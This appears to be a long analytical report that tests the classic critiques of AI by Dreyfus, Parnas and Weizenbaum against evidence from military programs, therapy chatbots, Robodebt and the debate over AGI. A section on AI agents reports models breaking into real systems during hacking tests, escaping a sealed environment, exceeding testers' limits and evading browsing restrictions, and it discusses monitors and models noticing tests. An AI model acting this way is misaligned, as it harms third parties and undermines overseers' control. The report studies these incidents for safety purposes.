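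If the system with the robot made clearly fewer mistakes about promises and remarks, that would strongly support Dreyfus's remedy, because a life of acting and having needs would have improved its sense of what matters elsewhere. If it became better only at physical tasks, the body would look like one more source of data. If the system without a robot did as well as people on every version, this kind of judgment would not require a body. The agents' large improvement on the Remote Labor Index without bodies is some evidence for that last outcome, but freelance clients usually say what they want, and Dreyfus was most concerned with situations in which nobody does.

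## What the military programs delivered, and what it shows about reliability

Chess programs and translators can now do much of what critics said machines could not. CPSR and David Parnas made a different argument, that people should not stake lives on software in situations nobody has foreseen or can test. They aimed it at two military programs, Strategic Computing and SDI. Neither program produced the system its critics feared, so neither tested their argument directly, though some of today's AI systems come closer to doing so.

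### Strategic Computing, project by project

DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993. Roland got the figure through a freedom of information request, because he and Shiman had never found an accounting. The program did not achieve machine intelligence. Its managers turned toward building faster computers, and when it ended on June 30, 1993, only the accountants noticed. Roland and Shiman report these results:

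| Project | Result |
|---|---|
| Battle management (Navy) | Two expert systems, FRESH and CASES, which the navy was using extensively by the late 1980s |
| Speech and language | Met or exceeded the goals of 1983 |
| DART, a planner for military transport | Cut planning from days or weeks to hours; helped move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990 |
| Parallel computers | Working machines, but very hard to program for most purposes |
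| Pilot's associate (Air Force) | Some useful components, then cancellation |
| Autonomous land vehicle (Army) | Cancellation, though a related research vehicle at Carnegie Mellon outdid anything that existed in 1983 |
| General-purpose expert system | Never worked; researchers could not combine the separate techniques |
| Machine vision | No method that consistently turned camera data into a coherent picture |

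By the fall of 1989 a program called Sphinx could recognize 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, almost as fast as the person spoke. But no program in the project could yet cope with noise and stress, as a fighter pilot's assistant would have had to. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that DART's help in the 1991 Gulf War was worth more than all the program's spending on AI. They give no figures, so the claim is better evidence that military planners valued DART than that it saved that much.

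The results mostly supported the two dissenters on the Defense Science Board's task force. Machine vision, which Frederick Brooks had doubted, was one of the program's biggest disappointments, and DART automated the kind of routine staff work that Robert Everett had wanted to automate first. Brooks had also called naval battle management a poor choice, but the navy's two systems helped with planning and analysis and did not replace the commander.

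Later writers disagree about the program as a whole. The reviewer in *Issues in Science and Technology* thought it "misleading to label the undertaking a failure", since complex technologies take decades to mature. Salisbury (2020) is harsher in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, pointing out that a vision system built for driving could not be adapted for a factory, and that faster computers did not solve this problem. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature.

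These explanations all differ from the one CPSR gave in 1984. The failed projects broke down while researchers were still trying to make the parts work and connect them, before the systems could meet anything unforeseen in war. The pilot's associate never entered service, so its behavior in a war remains unknown. But the systems that succeeded had narrow tasks, which supports one of the critics' premises, that each system works only within a limited range.

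Roland and Shiman found no evidence that Strategic Computing was secretly serving SDI, as some critics had feared, and the program produced no autonomous weapons. One late project would have given CPSR's members good reason to worry, though they had mostly turned to other subjects by then. The Survivable, Adaptive Planning Experiment, begun in 1988, aimed to revise the American plan for nuclear war in three days instead of eighteen months. It also aimed to cut the time to retarget weapons from eight hours to three minutes, even during an enemy strike, which would leave people little chance to notice a mistake.

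### What became of SDI

Fairlamb, who opposes missile defense, writes in the opinion piece *The Golden Dome* that SDI cost $30 billion before the government judged it technologically unattainable and ended it. *Missile Defense Reimagined* also says SDI never became operational, but credits it with advances in sensors, command systems and ground-based interceptors that later defenses used.

The SDI software was never finished, so nobody had to decide whether to trust it. Parnas's prediction that nobody could build it fits this outcome but doesn't explain it, because the Soviet Union, which SDI was meant to defend against, collapsed in 1991.

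The tests that did take place illustrate his point about realism. Inkstick's *A Former Star Wars Engineer Weighs In on the Golden Dome* interviews Schroer, an engineer who joined SDI in 1986. He recalls that it was "common knowledge in the business" that testers altered targets to make them easier to hit. Testers also knew the launch time in advance and could call off a test in bad weather. A successful test under these conditions shows that an interceptor can hit a missile, but is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker trying to fool it.

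The United States later deployed a smaller defense, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, whose interceptors are meant to hit warheads while they coast through space. Aerospace America's *The R&D Decisions That Will Shape the Success of Golden Dome* describes a rushed deployment in which realistic targets lagged behind the system's complexity. Government auditors then found that the system had needed considerable redesign and repair to be reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* adds that software that works on a test range is no longer proven once someone adapts it for battle. An enemy who changes tactics forces such adaptations.

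### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a defense against missile attacks by any country. That May he said the system, called Golden Dome, would be finished within three years and cost $175 billion. Scientific American calls it a successor to SDI because it would need weapons in space.

The Pentagon has since narrowed the aim. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, gave priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". He meant a surprise strike on the country's leaders, or an attack by a smaller hostile state. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a first stage would connect existing weapons and sensors by 2028, and a second would add new technology by 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years.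 The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that does everything the president ordered.

The narrower aim weakens some of the conditions that led Parnas to distrust missile defense software, but not all of them.

| Parnas's condition | Large attack by Russia or China | Small attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what the warheads and decoys will look like | Holds | Holds, though a weaker state may have simpler decoys |
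| Nobody knows which parts of the defense will survive | Holds | Weaker, since the attacker can destroy less |
| Nobody can test under realistic conditions | Holds | Weaker; testers can launch several missiles at once, but must still guess at the decoys |
| Nobody has time to repair the software | Holds | Holds |
| Nobody knows how much calculation the attack will require | Holds | Weaker, since designers can plan for a maximum |
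| Many systems have their own software, which changes separately | Holds | Holds, since the first stage joins systems from several services |

Russia or China could also launch a strike on the country's leaders. It might involve few missiles but very good decoys, so the first condition would fully hold.

Golden Dome's managers have adopted part of the Eastport Study Group's answer to Parnas, which was to loosen the design and pay more attention to the computing. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, says the design is "absolutely based on disaggregation". In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), he also says the first large tests were meant to check the software and the links between sensors and weapons. The Pentagon had not published the design by then, so outsiders could not judge whether its parts were independent enough for small tests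 to predict how the whole system would perform.

There are also doubts about how well the government will test the system. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) argues for testing hardware and software together from end to end, and cites a Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric. Testing the complete system would catch that kind of mistake, but it would not show how the system handles a decoy that nobody had thought of. A critic in Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gutted the office that would have overseen the tests, and that the program is exempt from the usual "fly before you buy" rule. Senator Mark Kelly had questioned the planned cuts to that office in June 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Kelly pushes Hegseth on Golden Dome reality, cutting Pentagon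 testers* (2025). He also doubted that any system could handle hundreds of missiles at once.

Funding cuts may stop the program before software problems do. Senate appropriators slashed a $17 billion request in November 2026, Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. Flight tests of the space-based interceptors are due to begin in 2027.

### Autonomous weapons

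Diplomats now discuss the "killer robots" that CPSR feared. On November 21, 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the treaty they met under requires consensus, so one country can block any decision. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on rules against machines that kill without human control or accountability. Activists say drones able to strike by themselves are already in use in a few conflicts, though not widely.

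Parnas's argument is weaker against drones than against a missile shield. An army can try drones in combat, see what goes wrong, correct the software before the next flight, and respond when the enemy adapts. But errors in combat may kill civilians. If thousands of drones run the same software, one error can also affect all of them at once, just as one trick might have defeated every layer of SDI. Human control would help where operators have time to notice that something is odd, but not where they approve targets too quickly to examine them.

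### AI agents in situations nobody planned

The best current evidence on unforeseen behavior comes from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one incident. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

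The testers had not accounted for the internet, much as the designers of the Thule radar had not accounted for the moon. But even an accurate understanding of the situation might not have prevented the attacks. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Anthropic called the behavior misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers intended. The company added that the models stuck to their assigned exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done.

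Other developers and testers had similar incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the testers had allowed and affected real people or organizations.

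This kind of trouble is more likely in hacking tests, because the testers ask for an attack and switch off some safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers less extreme cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

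In most of these cases Claude met an obstacle and found a way around it instead of stopping. Its behavior fit both DARPA's 1983 promise that machines would adapt to the unexpected and CPSR's reply that they would act inappropriately. An older program that lacks a rule for a situation will usually do something useless, which people can often spot, while an agent may do something effective that nobody wanted.

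### What has improved since 1985

AI companies can use the trial and error that missile defense did not allow, and on a large scale. They can release a new model to a small group, watch what happens, and correct or withdraw it before many people depend on it. Such testing is a good reason to trust an AI system more for drafting letters than for a task it will first perform in an emergency.

Monitoring is also better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Norbert Wiener wanted this kind of timely warning in 1960. But a monitor catches only what its designers thought to look for, and Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one.

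Proofs of correctness now cover programs much longer than the 500 lines Parnas mentioned. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. AI systems that write machine-checked mathematics may extend this method much further. Such proofs could strengthen the barriers around an AI model, like the one OpenAI's models escaped through. They can't yet do much for the model itself, because nobody knows how to specify exactly which forms it should not submit.

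Realistic testing is still a problem, and AI models have made it harder because they may notice that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may do this more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would pass for the wrong reason, like an interceptor aimed at an altered target. The company also warns that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, much as Parnas warned that small changes to a program can have large effects.

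In October METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to safeguards or training, and called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

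Limited ability is a poor long-term guarantee because developers are working to increase it. METR had much more access for a second review in November, which covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

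## Where machines have been given the tasks Weizenbaum wanted to keep human

Some of Weizenbaum's claims can be checked, although a machine that treats patients or decides cases well does not refute him. He expected patients treated by a machine to start seeing themselves as objects, warned that nobody would be responsible for a computer's decisions, and predicted that governments would use speech recognition to eavesdrop. Machines now do at least part of the work of treating patients, deciding cases and eavesdropping.

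### Therapy with a chatbot

In 1976 Lederberg asked whether anyone could show that computer therapy helped patients. In March 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot built on a language model. They had trained the chatbot, Therabot, on conversations based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful habits of thought. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for eight weeks, with daily reminders for the first four, and 104 to a waiting list.

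According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms among users of the chatbot Therabot fell by an average of 51 percent for depression and 31 percent for anxiety. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside appraisal, reports that after four weeks depression had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among Therabot users and by 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. Therabot therefore accounts for about 3.5 points, a little over half of its users' improvement. That is a worthwhile gain, but participants knew which group they were in, and people who answer an online advertisement for a therapy app probably already like the idea.

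Users rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. Weizenbaum would have called this relationship an illusion, but the ratings suggest that users did not feel like objects, although nobody asked them directly.

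The trial can't show whether Therabot's training in therapy mattered, because the comparison group had no chatbot to talk to. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy app with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment. Over three weeks, both programs reduced depression scores by nearly half a standard deviation more than no treatment did, but neither clearly improved anxiety or well-being. With only 147 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two programs.

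A Swedish trial tested whether it matters that a person writes the feedback in online therapy. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, enrolled 263 adults, most of whom took a nine-week online course with weekly written feedback. Either a therapist or an AI wrote the feedback, and the researchers told some participants the truth and others the opposite. All participants had agreed beforehand that they might be misled. Symptoms did not differ significantly according to who wrote the feedback or who participants thought had written it. The trial stopped well short of its planned 480 participants, so it doesn't prove that the AI was as good. When the researchers offered afterward to reveal the true source, only about a fifth of participants wanted to know.

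Both Therabot and the Swedish AI worked under supervision. Dartmouth's staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 replies. This supervision is close to the arrangement Colby proposed in 1966. Heinz said no such program was ready to work alone, and Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (July 2026) described Therabot as still in testing.

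### Companionship and dependence

Most people who confide in a chatbot do so without supervision. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

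People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign the amount of time, so people whose lives were getting worse may have talked to it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The assigned conditions had small effects, and not always the expected ones. For the same time spent, participants assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent.

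A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analyzed more than 3 million conversations automatically and surveyed 4,076 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, attracts people who want company. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 of its users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The association was weak, and loneliness could have caused the chatbot use instead. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that avoided this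 uncertainty about cause by assigning 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. Three weeks may be too short for friendships to lapse, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

### Harm and the law

The worst cases are too rare to show up in trials this small. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so these figures come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. ChatGPT is therefore often in a position where a therapist would have professional duties.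 The figures aren't evidence that it made anyone ill, since any group that large includes many people in crisis.

OpenAI said that retraining had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 percent. The clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Psychiatrists in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for signs of harm from chatbots, and found cases in which chatbots seemed to have made delusions worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Futurism reports that 181 notes mentioned chatbots and that dozens of patients were apparently harmed. Such a search can't show how often chatbots help, or whether the same patients would have become worse anyway. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, cautions that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the reports cannot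 prove causation.

Courts are now considering such claims. On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that it called its products safe although they encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also say it used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Character.AI went bankrupt that month after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). It had settled some of the cases. As of October 25, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*).

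Illinois came closest to the ban Weizenbaum wanted. Since August 2025, its law has barred companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions on its own. The law covers only services offered as therapy, so people in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT about a breakdown. It may therefore block a program that researchers have tested on patients but allow a general chatbot that was not designed for therapy.

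### Diagnosis and prescriptions

Diagnosis is a better task to delegate, because doctors can often find out later whether the answer was right. In October 2026 Microsoft AI published *Building Medical Superintelligence*, which compared its system MAI-DxO with a group of general physicians on simulated cases where both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time, and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

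These results are strong evidence that the machine can diagnose patients when given good information. But simulated patients do not leave out embarrassing symptoms or walk out before the tests, and a hospital would need to know how well the system performs with people who do.

Utah allows an AI to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), describes the program, which is by the company Nolla Health. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample, so the AI's autonomy depends on its record. Weizenbaum's objection hardly applies to choosing an acne cream, which takes little of the respect and understanding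 he wanted to protect. It applies much more to telling someone they have cancer, which a hospital can leave to a doctor even if a machine made the diagnosis.

### Robodebt

One of the best-documented failures of automated public decisions is Robodebt, the popular name for a program the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to find welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid. The program did not use AI. Benefits depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax office often had only a yearly figure, so the program spread that figure evenly over the year.

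Suppose a woman claimed benefits while unemployed for half the year, then earned A$1,600 every two weeks for the other half. Her total earnings were 13 × 1,600 = A$20,800, an average of A$800 over the year's 26 two-week periods. The program treated her as if she had earned A$800 in every period she was on benefits and had declared none of it. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips several years old.

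The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people in this way. It conceded in court in November 2019 that averaging did not prove a debt, and later repaid the money it had collected. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt bears out only part of Weizenbaum's warning about responsibility. The program made it easier for officials to avoid responsibility, but they were still responsible. Its victims received letters that few officials could explain. But the victims had good grounds for a challenge, and in 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, and it kept using the method. Lawyers had warned officials in 2014 that the method was not lawful, and the commission could identify the people who ignored this.

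At a conference in 1979, Weizenbaum gave computer scientists a simpler rule than his earlier guidelines: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do" (Fuchs-Kittowski 2023, *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*). Robodebt broke this rule, because a clerk who demanded money on the same evidence would also have acted wrongly. The rule does not help with tasks that people ought to do, such as judging a defendant, so Weizenbaum needed his stronger argument about shared experience for those.

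### Do human reviewers use their judgment?

European law is meant to keep a person involved in important decisions. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, generally lets people refuse decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. One exception is explicit consent, but a person who consents can still contest the result and ask for a human to step in. An employer or agency could try to avoid the rule by having someone sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about a German credit agency that a score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

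The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include programs that assess claims for public benefits or help judges apply the law. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

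Rules that require a person to review an algorithm's decisions work only if the reviewers use their judgment. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. In Poland, a program sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

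Reviewers who make few changes are not necessarily careless, because they should approve a machine's output when it is right. In the Swedish anxiety trial, a psychologist read every AI message before it went out and changed none, perhaps because none needed changing. Finding out would require planting mistakes in the messages to see whether the reviewer catches them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggested rating was right and 45 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 80 and 20 percent of the time. These were trained people looking at the evidence themselves, so a clerk with a long queue of cases will probably do no better.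 Agencies could plant errors in the same way and publish how many their reviewers catch.

Judges can be more independent of a machine's advice. Virginia gives judges a score estimating how likely some offenders are to reoffend. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the scores influenced sentences, but that judges often went easier on young defendants despite their high scores. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy.

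### Speech recognition

Weizenbaum was wrong to think that speech recognition might be too expensive even for a large hospital. Phones now include free dictation, and the Permanente Medical Group, a large American practice, reported in 2025 that more than 7,000 of its doctors had used AI to turn conversations into notes on about 2.5 million visits. Deaf people can read live captions of ordinary conversations, which few of them could have hired a typist to transcribe.

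Weizenbaum was right about the eavesdropping. In 2015 The Intercept reported, from documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the National Security Agency, which Weizenbaum had named, could turn phone calls into rough transcripts and search them. The technical limit he thought was holding the agency back was gone. Some American jails also use software to search prisoners' calls for suspicious words.

Lederberg's forecast that speech recognition would free people from typing out other people's words has also come true. Far more people use it for their own purposes than Weizenbaum expected, but nobody outside the agencies can count the calls they transcribe, so it's impossible to say whether personal use or surveillance is larger. Refusing to build the technology would have meant giving up both. Wiretapping laws can restrict surveillance without affecting personal use, although they depend on courts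 and legislators finding out what the agencies do.

### People who would otherwise get no help

The best argument for delegating therapy to machines is that the alternative is often no treatment at all. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that 23 percent of people with depression in rich countries receive even minimally adequate treatment, and 8 percent in poorer ones. Jacobson says there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider, and almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were getting no other treatment. The evidence points to moderate improvement rather than the cure that McCarthy asked Weizenbaum to imagine, but someone who would otherwise spend a year on a waiting list has good reason to accept that.

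Weizenbaum's advice to fix the institution first does little for patients who need help now. It is stronger as a warning about the long term, because a health service that has a cheap chatbot may stop hiring therapists. Researchers could check this by comparing staffing in places that do and don't adopt chatbots.

A similar argument applies in the law, because human judges are inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, found that a Colombian seeking asylum in Miami had an 88 percent chance of success with one judge and 5 percent with another in the same building. A program could at least treat identical applications identically, and researchers could test it by changing one fact at a time, which nobody can do with a judge. But an error in a program affects every case it applies to, as happened with Robodebt. Courts could get some of the benefit by leaving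 decisions to people and using programs to flag judges whose decisions are far from their colleagues'.

### What a correct decision leaves out

Better studies could answer several of the questions Weizenbaum raised. Researchers could test whether chatbots cause dependence by randomly assigning how long people talk to one and following them for a year instead of a month. They could ask patients directly whether treatment by a machine changed how they see themselves. They could also plant errors to check whether anyone is really supervising a system.

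No study can answer Weizenbaum's main question, which is whether a correct decision is acceptable when the machine that made it has never been a child, been ill or feared punishment. Virginia could change its score so that youth counts toward mercy, and the program might then recommend the same sentences as a kind judge. Someone who cares only about the sentence would then have no objection, but Weizenbaum still would. A survey could show how many defendants agree with him, but it could not settle whether they are right.

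A patient who knows that Therabot is a machine can decide whether that matters and stop using it at any time, so the state does not have to settle the question for everyone. The Swedish trial also found no sign that patients do better if they think a person is writing to them, which removes one excuse for deceiving them. A defendant, however, can't choose the judge or leave the courtroom. Where people have no choice, the state has good reason to keep the decision with a person who can explain it and answer for it, even if a program would be right slightly more often.

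## Which of the old arguments return in today's calls to abandon AGI

Weizenbaum wanted people to keep certain tasks for themselves, however capable machines became. Some critics now go further, asking AI developers to drop AGI as a goal and build well-scoped systems, each with a stated task, stated conditions of use and tests that match them. Their case includes versions of all four old objections, along with some arguments that hardly came up in 1980.

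### Three statements of the position

In 2024 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who heads the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle*, named for a group of ideologies that they blame for the race to build AGI. They also make an engineering argument that is separate from that history. They argue that if a company builds a system that can supposedly perform any task, nobody can design tests to determine what people should and should not use it for (summarized in Jaiswal 2025, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*). Gebru and Torres therefore ask researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems".

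Gebru (2026), in *Frugal AI*, compares speech recognition with ChatGPT. A speech recognizer turns a recording into words, so anyone can check the words against the recording. ChatGPT accepts any input and can produce any output. She says engineers don't normally design things that way, just as nobody designs a single vehicle to carry one person, a hundred people or a helicopter, by land or by sea.

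A year after Gebru and Torres, sixteen researchers made a milder request. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) ask the field to name specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and let more communities and disciplines help choose them. They warn of traps such as "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Their second recommendation would still leave room for some researchers to pursue AGI, so they want to demote the goal rather than abolish it.

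In *The AI Con* (2025), a book for the general public, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at DAIR, argue that companies use hype about AI to justify bad products and worse jobs. They don't reject machine learning altogether. In an extract from the book, *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, they praise applications that are "well scoped, well tested", such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of an X-ray need the closest look.

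| Objection | Old form | Present form | Do the present critics cite the old ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Machines can't do what their builders promise | Nobody has said clearly what AGI is, and it may not be possible | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the Dreyfus brothers, through a later writer |
| Reliability | Nobody can test the software under real conditions | Nobody can test a system that has no stated task | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite neither Parnas nor CPSR |
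| Delegation | Some tasks belong to people | Officials trust machines with decisions that ruin lives | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues and Bender and Hanna cite Weizenbaum, mostly on other points |
| Design choice | Employers chose machines that took control from workers | Companies choose huge models over small local tools | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite recent work on participation, but not Noble |

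### From "impossible" to "undefined"

Dreyfus told AI researchers that they would fail, while today's critics more often complain that nobody could tell whether they had succeeded. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collected differing definitions of AGI and related ideas. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must walk into an ordinary American home and make a cup of coffee. An AI agent might do most office work and still fail Wozniak's test.

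They include Weizenbaum in the collection because he wrote in 1976 that intelligence is "a meaningless concept in and of itself" until someone specifies a domain of thought and action. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart had argued in an earlier paper, *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), that such disagreements are to be expected because people's political and ethical values shape what they count as intelligence. They also warned that skeptics sometimes attack AGI as if everyone meant the same thing by it.

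One reply is to define AGI better. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this in 2023, grading systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out such efforts succeeding, but argue that "intelligence" and "generality" have become so glamorous that even a careful definition would feed the hype.

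That is a good reason to avoid a slogan, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can build AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves compare intelligence to health, another idea loaded with values. Doctors make people healthier without an agreed definition of health, mostly by treating particular diseases. The comparison supports the paper's advice to pick specific goals, but it gives no reason to expect that a field with a vague goal will make no progress.

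Bender and Hanna are closer to Dreyfus. On their podcast, Bender set out to explain why AGI was not inevitable "nor possibly even real". Their book treats the promise that AI will soon do science as hype, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that judgment out of date. A review, *"The AI Con" Con*, argues that their picture of AI was accurate in 2020 and has not been updated. That is a fair criticism of what they say AI can do, but their stories about people who trusted it hold up better. Asking a chatbot whether it wrote an essay would be a poor test even if the chatbot were more capable. In 2023 a professor in Texas did this with his students' essays, believed ChatGPT's answers, and gave the whole class incomplete grades.

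Dreyfus's idea that a machine without human concerns would fail to be intelligent has returned, in altered form, as advice about what kind of AI to build. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, whom Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote, draws on the Dreyfus brothers to argue that AI must see the world roughly as people do if it is to help them. Otherwise, people would find it unintelligible, and so "at best unreliable and at worst unsafe". Unlike Dreyfus, Summerfield allows that such a machine might be very intelligent, and he sees that as the danger.

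### Testing a system with no stated task

Brian Cantwell Smith and Parnas worried about specifications that left things out. Gebru and Torres go further, arguing that a system meant for everything has no specification to check. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues repeat Gebru and Torres's point that engineers test a product under "standard operating conditions", which an all-purpose system doesn't have.

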